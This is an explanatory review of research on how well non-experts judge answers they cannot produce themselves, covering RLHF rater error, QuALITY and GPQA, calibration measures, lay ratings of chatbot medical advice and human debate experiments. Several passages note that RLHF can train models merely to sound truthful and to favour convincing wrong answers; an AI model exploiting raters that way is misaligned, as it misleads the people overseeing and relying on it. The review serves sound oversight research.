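# How accurately non-experts judge answers they could not produce themselves

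## How the accuracy of a non-expert judge is measured

A non-expert judge is a person who must decide whether an answer is right without the knowledge, skill, text or time needed to produce it. Patients do this with a diagnosis, and jurors do it when two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell. Artificial intelligence researchers began studying such judgments in the early 2020s, because language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) were beginning to answer questions that the people using and training them could not. A typical experiment gives people a question, some possible answers and perhaps an adviser, and counts how often they end up with the right answer. An attentive judge might score 80%, but so would a judge who accepts every answer if 80% of the answers shown are right.

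### Producing an answer and recognising one

Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes moments. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions. Someone who cannot work out whether a bridge will hold gains little from hearing "yes", because checking that answer requires the same calculation. In their view, evaluation becomes easier again when the answer comes with an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Most of the human experiments are close to this exception because they use short answers and few options. Any help for the judge must therefore come from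 the accompanying arguments and evidence, which an adviser can also supply for a wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, so it relies only on their ability to recognize good outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which they preferred. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the robot or game player was trained to raise the predicted score. The method was meant for tasks in which people can only "recognize" good behaviour, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Developers now apply the same method to written answers, where raters' mistakes enter the training signal. Christiano and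 colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater picks at random, but while random mistakes tend to average out, a consistent preference for convincing wrong answers does not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats the judge's ability to tell good outputs from bad as a limit on how good the model can become. In its simulation of selecting the best of 4,096 candidates, a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved about half the gain of a perfect judge.

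### What the judge lacks

The expertise gap is what the answerer has and the judge lacks. Experimenters can create it by letting only the answerer read a text, such as a story. They can also ask questions that require skill or knowledge the judge lacks, such as the very hard science questions in GPQA, or give the judge too little time.

Withholding a text is the easiest of these designs to control. Experimenters can be certain that the judge doesn't know what the text says, and they can measure how well an informed judge would score by providing it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also recommends this design over one where the judge is less able than the advisers, because judges who know something about the subject can ignore the advisers and answer from their own knowledge, so the experiment no longer measures how much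 the advisers help. The recommendation is based on trials with language models as judges, but the worry applies to people too.

The drawback of withholding a text is that the gap is unusually easy to close, because every quotation gives the judge part of what was missing. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the whole story and eliminate the gap. A quotation from a chemistry textbook helps much less if the reader cannot follow it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the gap in such research should ideally come from differences in several capabilities. They added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, but their judges were language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a gap in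 knowledge by asking human judges about ten scientific and technical developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror-image molecules. They concede that even these questions are simple in structure. The questions test whether a judge can settle an unfamiliar fact, which is much less demanding than following a long chain of reasoning.

The other gaps between a judge and an expert tend to involve time as well. A judge who hasn't read a short story could become an expert on it in under an hour, while one without a chemistry degree would need years to become an expert in chemistry.

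### What the judge has to decide

The judge's task also comes in several forms, and a percentage from one does not translate directly into another. When judges choose among four answers, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, and when they choose between two, 50%. Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / n

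If the judge guesses at random whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 60% means that they knew 47% of the answers if there were four options, but only 20% if there were two.

When a judge accepts or rejects a single answer, the judge's accuracy has no fixed chance level. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, but one who accepts every answer is right as often as the answerer is. This form of judging also matters most in daily use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that in practice the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

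Most experiments with advisers use debate or consultancy. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, which in most experiments is right half the time. The judge usually sees both options but hears a case for only one, so the decision is close to accepting or rejecting the adviser's answer.

### Accuracy and the false acceptance rate

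Accuracy is the share of a judge's decisions that match the reference answer, which the experimenters treat as correct. The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that judges accept. When a judge accepts or rejects single answers, accuracy depends only on the share p of answers that are right, the share h of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate f.

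accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, 80 of them right, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge correctly accepts 72 answers and correctly rejects 8, for an accuracy of 80%. Accepting every answer unread would also give an accuracy of 80%. But the judge catches 8 of the 20 wrong answers while rejecting 8 right ones, and 86% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 80% of the original batch. Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it gives equal weight to losing a right answer and catching an error, whereas someone checking drug doses would give more weight to catching the error.

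The same judge looks quite different when the mix of answers changes:

| Right answers out of 100 | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Errors caught | Right answers thrown out | Share right among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 50% | 20 of 50 | 5 | 60% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% | 8 of 20 | 8 | 86% |
| 95 | 87.5% | 95% | 2 of 5 | 9.5 | 97% |

When half the answers are right, the judge's verdicts are 15 percentage points more accurate than accepting every answer, but when 95% are right, they are 7.5 points less accurate. At these acceptance rates, the two methods are equally accurate when 80% of the answers are right, because the judge then rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. The more often the answerer is right, the better the judge must be at telling right answers from wrong ones for checking to raise accuracy.

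Most consultancy experiments fall in the top row of the table. Michael and colleagues deliberately chose an even split of right and wrong answers, to make consultancy comparable with debate and to imitate a worst case of RLHF. They say that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues think the even split probably makes consultancy a weak standard for debate to beat. The table holds the judge's two acceptance rates fixed, but people who learn that an answerer is usually right may start to accept more answers, including wrong ones. If so, a false acceptance rate measured with half the answers wrong is likely to be too low for a setting where errors are rare.

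### Calibration

In many experiments, judges choose an answer and state how confident they are in it. Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. For example, a well-calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when they state 70% confidence. Calibration matters because a judge whose confidence is reliable can pass the cases they are unsure about to someone better informed.

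Michael and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted judgements by stated confidence into bins ten percentage points wide, took the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaged those differences, giving fuller bins more weight. Khan and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 or 0. Lower is better on both measures, and zero is perfect, but they can give different results. A judge who answers "50%" to every two-option question and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero, though the answers are useless. That judge's Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a judge who says 90% and is right 90% of the time. Because the Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, a low score alone does not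 establish good calibration.

Judges' stated confidence is informative only if they report it honestly, so Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that rewards honesty. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they placed on the reference answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument. Before that deduction, a judge who says 50% scores −1 whether right or wrong, while one who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so overstating confidence lowers a judge's average over time. The judges competed on a leaderboard for the best average score, but were paid by the hour regardless of score.

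### The share of the gap closed

Whether an adviser helped depends on what the judge would have done alone and on what anyone could have done. The unaided baseline is the accuracy of judges who see only the question and the possible answers. The expert ceiling is the accuracy of people who have the missing text, training or time. With these two figures the effect of help becomes a fraction:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with help − unaided baseline) / (expert ceiling − unaided baseline)

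If judges score 50% alone and 80% with an adviser, and experts score 90%, the adviser has closed 30 of the 40 points between the judges and the experts, a ratio of 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the judges do as well as experts, 0 means the help made no difference, and a negative ratio means it lowered the judges' score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the ratio as "performance gap recovered" for experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. Khan and colleagues then applied it to judges of debates.

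The share of the gap closed is accurate only if the baseline and the ceiling are. Raising the ceiling in the example from 90% to 95% lowers the share from 75% to 67%. When the gap is small, a small error in the helped score changes the share a lot. With a baseline of 84% and a ceiling of 90%, a two-point error changes it by about 33 percentage points.

A judge's baseline, meaning their accuracy without help, is hard to measure. One method is to ask the same judges for an answer before they get help, as Carro and colleagues did, which keeps the people and the questions constant. Another is to run a separate test. Khan and colleagues took their human baseline of 60% from 24 questions that were not among the 47 in their main test. With only 24 questions, the baseline shifts by about four points if everybody gets one question right instead of wrong. Chance cannot replace a measured baseline,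 because people who feel they have no idea of the answer may still do better than a coin when they have to choose, since the wording of the options gives something away. On a comparable set of questions, Michael and colleagues' judges seemed to feel this unsure, beginning 91% of debates with a stated probability between 45% and 55%.

Judges can also start below chance. In Carro and colleagues' single-judge debate experiment, people picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading any argument. The researchers had written false statements to match the true ones in detail and rough length, and had aimed for topics on which about half the judges would start with the wrong general belief. Such a baseline reflects the choice of questions at least as much as the public's knowledge.

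### QuALITY and its hard subset

Many of the debate experiments draw their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, most of them science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The texts run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words. They average 5,159 tokens, the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that language models process, so the average in words is somewhat lower. One question, which *L-Eval* (2023) reprints, is why a character named Syme accepted a mission with a man named Tate. The options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he expected to collect a reward along the way, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life. All four are plausible, so a judge who hasn't read the story has little basis for choosing between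 them.

Twenty-two freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read texts in full and each wrote ten questions per text, with four options for each question. Five other people then tested each question under a time limit. They saw the question and options first, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and had five more seconds to answer after it disappeared. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit, spending 50 to 60 minutes on it and its 20 questions. A question went into the hard subset if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers agreed on an answer and found the question clear. Writers earned a bonus for each of the 3,360 questions that qualified, just under half the dataset.

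"Hard" here means that the answer is hard to find in a hurry, which is weak evidence of how much thought the question takes once someone has read the story. The label is also noisy because it rests on five people. If 60% of all hurried readers could answer a question, most of a random five would still fail about 32% of the time, and the question would enter the hard subset.

Keeping only questions that hurried readers got wrong removes many that a single sentence can settle. Michael and colleagues went further and dropped questions that unhurried readers thought answerable from a sentence or two. Khan and colleagues applied a similar filter, and also required every unhurried reader to have chosen the reference answer and called the question unambiguous. The remaining questions are hard to answer with a quick search, which makes the adviser's job harder, because an honest adviser can seldom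 persuade the judge with one quotation. Informed people also agree on the answers, which raises the expert ceiling and leaves plenty of room for help to improve the judge's accuracy. The filters exclude questions on which experts disagree, which are fairly common in medicine and economics.

Reducing the four options to two also affects the results. Both teams paired the right answer with the "best distractor", the wrong option that unhurried readers most often named as the most tempting. Kenton and colleagues paired it with a randomly chosen wrong option, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with those of the other two teams, even on the same dataset. Khan and colleagues used the best distractor because language models tend to give up when told to defend an obviously false answer, and a story usually contains quotations that make the best distractor look true. Human judges are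 therefore tested against the most tempting error available, which probably understates how well they would do against ordinary mistakes. It may be the fairer test for RLHF, though, since training that rewards whatever raters approve will favour the wrong answers they find most tempting. However, readers did not agree much on which wrong option was the most tempting. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.21 for the best distractor and 0.71 for the answers themselves, so some of the "best" distractors are probably not especially tempting.

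The answer options can also contain clues to the correct answer. In 2021, the best of Pang and colleagues' models that saw only the question and the four options scored 43.3% on the full dataset and 38.2% on the hard subset, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. An unaided person may notice some of the same clues.

The ceiling comes from Pang and colleagues, who had three new readers answer each of 367 questions with the text in hand and took the majority vote. It matched the reference answer on 93.5% of all the questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Khan and colleagues ran no expert test with people and used the 89% instead, but it fits their experiment only loosely. A majority vote can correct individual mistakes, so single readers would probably have scored lower. However, Pang and colleagues' readers chose from four options, while a debate judge chooses from two, and they faced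 hard questions that Khan and colleagues' filters would have removed. Both differences probably lowered the readers' score. Khan and colleagues expect 89% to be a lower bound. If they are right, any share of the gap computed from it is too high.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Part of the gap between the ceiling and 100% comes from the questions and their reference answers rather than from readers. The reference answers in QuALITY are majority votes, and in about 4% of the questions originally written, the vote went against the answer marked by the question's own writer. *L-Eval*, which reused 202 of the questions, had to correct or delete some because of annotation errors. Problems remain even with stricter filtering. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every unhurried reader had picked the reference answer, then asked their debaters, who had studied the stories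 closely, whether that answer was correct. The debaters rated 10% of the questions as wholly arguable and 3% as having a reference answer that was more likely wrong than right. Counting an arguable question as half a chance of success, the researchers put the ceiling at about 92.5%. They add that it could be higher, because a person can often guess which answer the question writer intended while disagreeing with it. Their judges were instructed to guess the intended answer even when they disagreed with it.

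When the questions are not about fiction, gaps in the experimenters' own knowledge can cause errors in the answer key. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from sources such as NASA's published material, and no specialist in the subjects checked them. They score as true the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The ban covered supersonic flight over land, and Concorde later served New York and Washington. A judge who knew this might hesitate to call the statement true.

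The effect of wrong reference answers on a judge's score is easy to estimate for two-option questions. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the other option is correct, a perfect judge scores 95%. A judge who is right 90% of the time scores 86%, because the judge loses points for answering the faulty questions correctly and gains only a few for answering them incorrectly. When scores are close to the maximum, a difference of two or three points between two kinds of help can come from a handful of faulty questions.

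## Judging hard answers without an adviser

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") to contain questions that an hour of reading would not settle, unlike questions about a short story. Its 448 questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four options. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from outside the field also tried, with unrestricted web access, and spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average. These non-experts scored 34%, against 25% for blind guessing, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026).

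### Experts and non-experts on the same questions

GPQA offered the non-experts large bonuses for right answers, so they had good reason to try. After allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 34% means they knew the answer to 12% of the questions, compared with 20% for Khan and colleagues' unaided judges on stories they had not read. The 12% may be a little low, because GPQA's question writers designed the wrong options to attract non-experts, and people drawn to those options do worse than they would by guessing at random.

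The experts chose the reference answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the expert afterwards described a mistake of their own, and counting those answers as correct raises the score to 74%. The other 26% of answers resulted from a mixture of faulty questions and mistakes the experts never recognised. These figures cover all the questions the team collected, including some it later dropped.

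Faulty questions cannot explain the non-experts' result. Even if all 26% were faulty and the non-experts scored 25% on them, as guessers would, they would have scored only about 37% on the sound questions, still far below the experts. The non-experts' margin above chance was roughly a fifth of the experts' margin, whichever expert figure one uses.

### What a choice between bare options tests

GPQA's non-experts chose from options that included the right answer, so their score is evidence against the idea that people will know a right answer when they see it. But they saw no worked solutions. When the options are four numbers, the usual way to check one is to do the calculation, which is the same work as producing the answer. Leike and colleagues expected evaluation to become easier when an explanation comes with the answer, but GPQA does not test this. A non-expert who fails to pick the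 right number might still find the faulty line in a page of reasoning.

Answer options sometimes allow a shortcut. One expert who had made a careless mistake on a quantum computing question later said that a solver could skip the calculation and look for the options that met certain mathematical conditions. Checking those conditions takes much less work than the full calculation. But a solver has to know the conditions and recognize that they apply to the question, so the shortcut is available mainly to people who could also have done the calculation.

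### The Diamond subset and current models

Scores for AI models usually refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts chose the reference answer or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Three non-experts attempted each question, so at most one of them could be right, and their score on the subset could not exceed 33%, however able they were.

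Suppose every non-expert has a 34% chance of answering each question correctly. About 73% of the questions would then pass the non-expert part of the filter, and the same people would have scored only 20% on those questions. Three new people of equal ability would score 34% on them. Selection affects QuALITY's hard subset in the same way, because that subset depends on the failures of hurried readers. Selection also raises the expert score on Diamond, which the trade magazine R&D World gives as 81.2%, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The unfiltered scores, 34% for non-experts and 65% for experts, are the better guide to the expertise gap.

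AI models have since outscored the experts. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45% in September, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on these questions because scores have saturated. A non-expert who overrules such a model after half an hour of searching will usually be rejecting a correct answer. The best model misses about seven of the 198 questions. A judge can improve on its answers only by identifying those seven errors, and nothing in the GPQA validation suggests that non-experts could do so.

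Some of the seven may be errors in the reference answers, which are also hard for a non-expert to confirm. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searches for faulty reference answers by looking at which models disagree with them. It flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. Typically, weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger ones converged on one plausible option that was marked wrong. Either the strong models share a mistake or the reference answer is wrong. For its main accuracy figures, the audit counted every GPQA reference answer as correct because non-experts cannot reliably judge the subject matter.

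### Why searching the web does not close the gap

The GPQA scores do not show where the searches went wrong, but a much simpler chemistry question shows how a search can go wrong: which product forms when propene reacts with hydrogen bromide in the presence of a peroxide? The standard textbook product is 2-bromopropane, but with a peroxide present, the main product is 1-bromopropane. A chemist knows that the word "peroxide" decides the answer. A non-expert sees several unfamiliar words that seem equally important and may well leave that one out of the search.

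Suppose the judge finds a page about the effect of peroxides. If the question had been about hydrogen chloride, which does not show the effect, that page would have misled them. The page and the question would use nearly all the same words, and the judge would need to know some chemistry to see that the one difference matters.

Someone who cannot tell whether a web page is relevant has to judge it by other features. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating answers from language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Those people were not rating web pages, but a page about the wrong reaction can also be long, formal and well referenced.

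Mistakes in a question's wording also make its answers harder to judge. The quantum computing question applied a technical term to the wrong kind of object. One expert answered the question as its writer had intended, and another corrected the term and cited a reference. A non-expert who searched for the phrase as printed would not have known it was a mistake.

Often no web page contains the answer. In a synthesis problem, the product of one reaction is the starting material for the next, and the judge has to apply a rule at each stage to a molecule that no website discusses. A judge who gets each step right 80% of the time will complete five steps without a mistake 33% of the time, while an expert who is right 97% of the time will do so 86% of the time. A judge who makes a mistake at the second step gets no warning, because they can still work through the remaining steps and reach a definite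 result, quite possibly one of the wrong options.

More time helps with some of this, since an afternoon is enough to learn what a peroxide does. But the questions require knowing many such facts and being in the habit of noticing which ones apply, and half an hour per question is not enough to acquire either.

### Laypeople rating professional answers

In daily life, people more often face a single piece of advice than four options. In experiments on such advice, participants may choose which of two answers they prefer, say how much they trust an answer, or classify it as right or wrong. Only the classifications, when checked against whether the answers are in fact right, measure how accurately participants judge.

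In preference studies, people tend to favour AI answers. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's advice was shorter (an average of 124 words against 170) and harder to read, and the researchers suggest that people may have taken complexity for quality. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that people in many cases judged models' answers more complete, informative or helpful than physicians' answers. These preferences could be sound, but neither result shows that people could have told if the AI answers were worse.

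People's trust in an answer can depend on who they think wrote it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 100 people answers to medical questions and told each person that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in accurate AI answers. The labels generally had little effect on the other ratings, including whether people considered an answer valid.

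The same researchers had the language model GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site, and asked four physicians whether each answer was accurate. Then 96 laypeople, who did not know the sources, judged ten answers each. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. With equal numbers of each, these judges would be right 54% of the time, four points better than someone who calls everything valid. They accepted only 81% of the answers that doctors had written.

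The 87% is not quite a false acceptance rate, because the low-accuracy group included answers that no physician had rejected. For example, an answer that three physicians rated "maybe" accurate and one rated "yes" went into that group. GPT-3 is an old model, and its errors may differ from those of current systems.

A more recent experiment provides better evidence about laypeople. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people how far they agreed that each of 15 pieces of chatbot advice on common complaints was accurate. Ten of the pieces were accurate and five were inaccurate.

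| Advice | Called accurate | Neutral | Called inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong: rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Wrong: headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Wrong: heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Wrong: child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Right: average of ten | 75% | 11% | 14% |

On average, 23% of participants accepted the wrong advice and 75% accepted the right advice, a much wider gap than for GPT-3's answers. How much participants gained by checking the advice depends on how neutral replies are counted. Accepting all 15 pieces would be right 67% of the time. If neutral replies count as mistakes, participants were right 69% of the time. If neutral replies are excluded, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for accepting everything in the same cases. The second calculation better describes people who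 can say "I don't know" and then ask a doctor.

The participants caught the wrong advice on heartburn far more often than the wrong advice on chest pain, where a mistake could be fatal. Each complaint had only one wrong answer, so this difference may reflect how those errors were worded more than what people know about the conditions. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI to write the inaccurate advice and labelled its accuracy themselves, without a clinician. Deliberate errors about familiar symptoms are probably easier to spot than the errors GPT-3 made when answering real patients, which would explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

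Participants here also trusted the inaccurate advice less, rating it about two points lower on a seven-point scale. Those who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the advice significantly more or less than others did. Because this result concerns trust, it does not show whether they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

Most users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. But they could not report errors they hadn't noticed, and such errors are likely to be most common on the subjects people know least.

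*Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether reviewers could tell an original machine learning research design from a version the researchers had altered. Eighty-three reviewers from an annotation company judged 100 pairs, and nine specialists, all late-stage doctoral students or graduates, judged another 110. Together, they picked the original in 123 of the 210 pairs (59%) and the altered version in 73, and called 14 unclear. On 79 pairs that none of three baseline AI models had solved, they picked the original 51% of the time.

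The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult pairs, so 59% understates how reviewers would do on the full set. It is also unclear what a "wrong" choice means, because the exercise was meant to test whether the alterations had really made the designs worse. A reviewer who preferred an altered design may have been fooled or may have been right. When the reference answer itself depends on expert judgment, a low score can result from poor judging or from errors in the answer key, and one reviewer per pair is too few to tell which.

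### Comparing solving with grading

The most direct test of whether checking an answer is easier than producing one would have the same people do both. Each person would solve a random half of a set of problems and grade proposed answers to the other half, with equal time for each task. The percentages correct would still need adjusting, because a guess is right half the time when grading but almost never when the solver has to write down a number.

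Suppose a student grades each answer by solving the problem and comparing results, and tosses a coin when they cannot solve it. A student who solves 40% of the problems will, on average, grade 70% of the answers correctly, because they will also guess right on half of the remaining 60%. Checking is easier than producing only if the student's grading score is higher than this calculation predicts.

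Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out the grading half of such an experiment in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Nineteen undergraduates judged a language model's answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, half of which the model had answered correctly. Each student saw eight problems with only the final answer and eight others with the model's full explanation. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use paper or a calculator. They were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation.

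By the formula, students would achieve 83.6% if they could solve 67% of the problems. Zhu and colleagues did not ask them to solve any, so the result fits equally well whether checking is easier than solving or the students worked out the answers in their heads. The students were also not typical non-experts. To enter the study, they had to correctly grade at least four of five similar answers and one easier one, so the researchers chose participants for the skill they went on to measure.

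The small fall in accuracy with explanations comes to four judgments, out of 152 of each kind, which is too few to show that explanations do harm. The result does suggest that a worked solution adds little for people who can already handle the problem. Language models that judged without first reasoning gained far more, rising from 55% with the bare answer to 85% with the explanation. Part of that gain comes from the choice of problems. Zhu and colleagues drew half of them from cases in which such a quick judgment of the bare answer was wrong, so the starting score was bound to be near 50%. These students' results can't show whether people who cannot solve the problems would gain as much from reading a solution, or would mainly become more willing to accept wrong answers.

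### Answers that carry their own check

Some answers need no such experiment because anyone can check them by a fixed procedure. For example, a judge can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. The result doesn't depend on who proposed the factors, how confident that person sounded or how they found them. The judge would accept wrong factors only by making a mistake in the multiplication, and a calculator removes that risk.

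A program with a full test suite comes close to this. The judge can run the tests instead of reading the code, but the result is only as reliable as the tests. If a test for a sorting program checks only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A second test, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, would catch this error. The judge still has to decide whether the tests cover everything that matters, and that can take a good deal of programming experience.

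Machine-checked proofs extend the same idea to arguments that are too long for anyone to read. The mathematician writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such proof, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic produced it using the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Lean's community certified it a day after its release. People could accept the proof without following the argument, but someone had to confirm that the formal statement at the top is the hypothesis and that its definitions mean what mathematicians mean by them. A layperson cannot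 do this, but a specialist can do it by checking a few pages.

At the other extreme, some answers are easy to check because the judge already has everything needed to check them. Kelly and colleagues collected questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Several leading models still get some of these wrong, and anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake. People who catch these errors may come to believe they would also catch errors that are harder to check.

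Most professional advice has no test of either sort. A nurse can confirm a dose by multiplying the patient's weight by the recommended amount per kilogram, but that does not show that the drug suits this patient, that it is safe with their other drugs, or that the diagnosis was right. Each of those questions needs its own judgment, and trained people judge them differently. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each reviewed the same 70 chatbot answers to questions about medicines. The beginner reported factual errors in 46% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert must therefore have reported errors in at least 16 answers where the advanced evaluator reported none.

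## Human experts arguing about a text the judge cannot read

Someone who cannot check an answer alone can listen to people who know more. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which has won. The idea depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so that a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth. Researchers at New York University published three experiments in 2022 and 2023 that tested the idea with people doing the arguing. All three used stories and hard questions from QuALITY, with one right and one wrong option for each question. Reading arguments did not make judges more accurate in the first two experiments, but in the third, judges who heard a debate did better than judges who heard a single adviser.

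### Arguments alongside a quick look at the story

For the first experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one option per question (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and supported it with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Half the arguments were for wrong options. When a judge chose the option a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

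The judges were 194 online workers. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the full story. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw both writers' excerpts, and on the rest they saw the excerpts and the arguments. Each worker rotated through these conditions but never judged the same question twice.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy | Median time used |
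|---|---|---|
| Story | 63–70% | 69 seconds |
| Story and excerpts | 72–74% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 68–72% | 57 seconds |

Each range covers three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong option. Within these groups, the excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. The excerpts helped even though a writer defending the wrong answer had chosen half of them. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to that place in the story, so a misleading excerpt may still have led some judges to the right page.

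Two full-length arguments total about 170 words and take well over half a minute to read, yet the median time rose by only three seconds. Many judges must have skimmed the arguments or read them instead of the story. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, either from the start or after the arguments misled them. Judges who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Lack of time does not seem to be the main reason the arguments didn't help, because trials with limits of 60 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

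The arguments did influence the judges, but in ways that had little to do with which answer was correct. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its option, and every extra excerpt made them 4.2 percentage points more likely. Right and wrong arguments did not differ significantly in length, so preferring longer arguments could not help judges choose correctly.

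Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate had failed because each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, and so had not pointed out its flaws.

### Adding counter-arguments

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added the missing replies by having new writers read the old arguments and write counter-arguments. One question concerned an alien ship that had captured some people. In both answer options the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed, to its masters in the right option and to bounty hunters in the wrong one. Both original writers quoted the same passage, in which the ship's machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One of them added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument quoted a different passage,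 according to which the masters only wanted to question and examine the passengers. This gave the judge a reason to prefer one option, which the first two arguments had done little to provide.

The researchers also chose better judges and gave them more time. They tried out 32 freelancers, kept the 16 most accurate, and allowed five minutes per judgment with the story open. Judges answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they answered other questions with the excerpts but no arguments. Judges could also abstain, and at first the bonuses made answering worthwhile only if they were at least 60% sure.

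On the first judgment, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% and abstained on the rest. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. Counter-arguments did not help either. On the second judgment, judges were right 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% without any. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Judges abstained far more often and made fewer mistakes, to about the same extent with and without arguments. On the second judgment, they were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. No difference between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

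Poor writing does not explain this result. Members of the team read four of the stories and gave the arguments and counter-arguments average scores between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10. Between 85% and 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they addressed. The raters noticed, however, that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, allowed a reasonable case for both options. Even a perfect exchange might leave a judge undecided on those questions.

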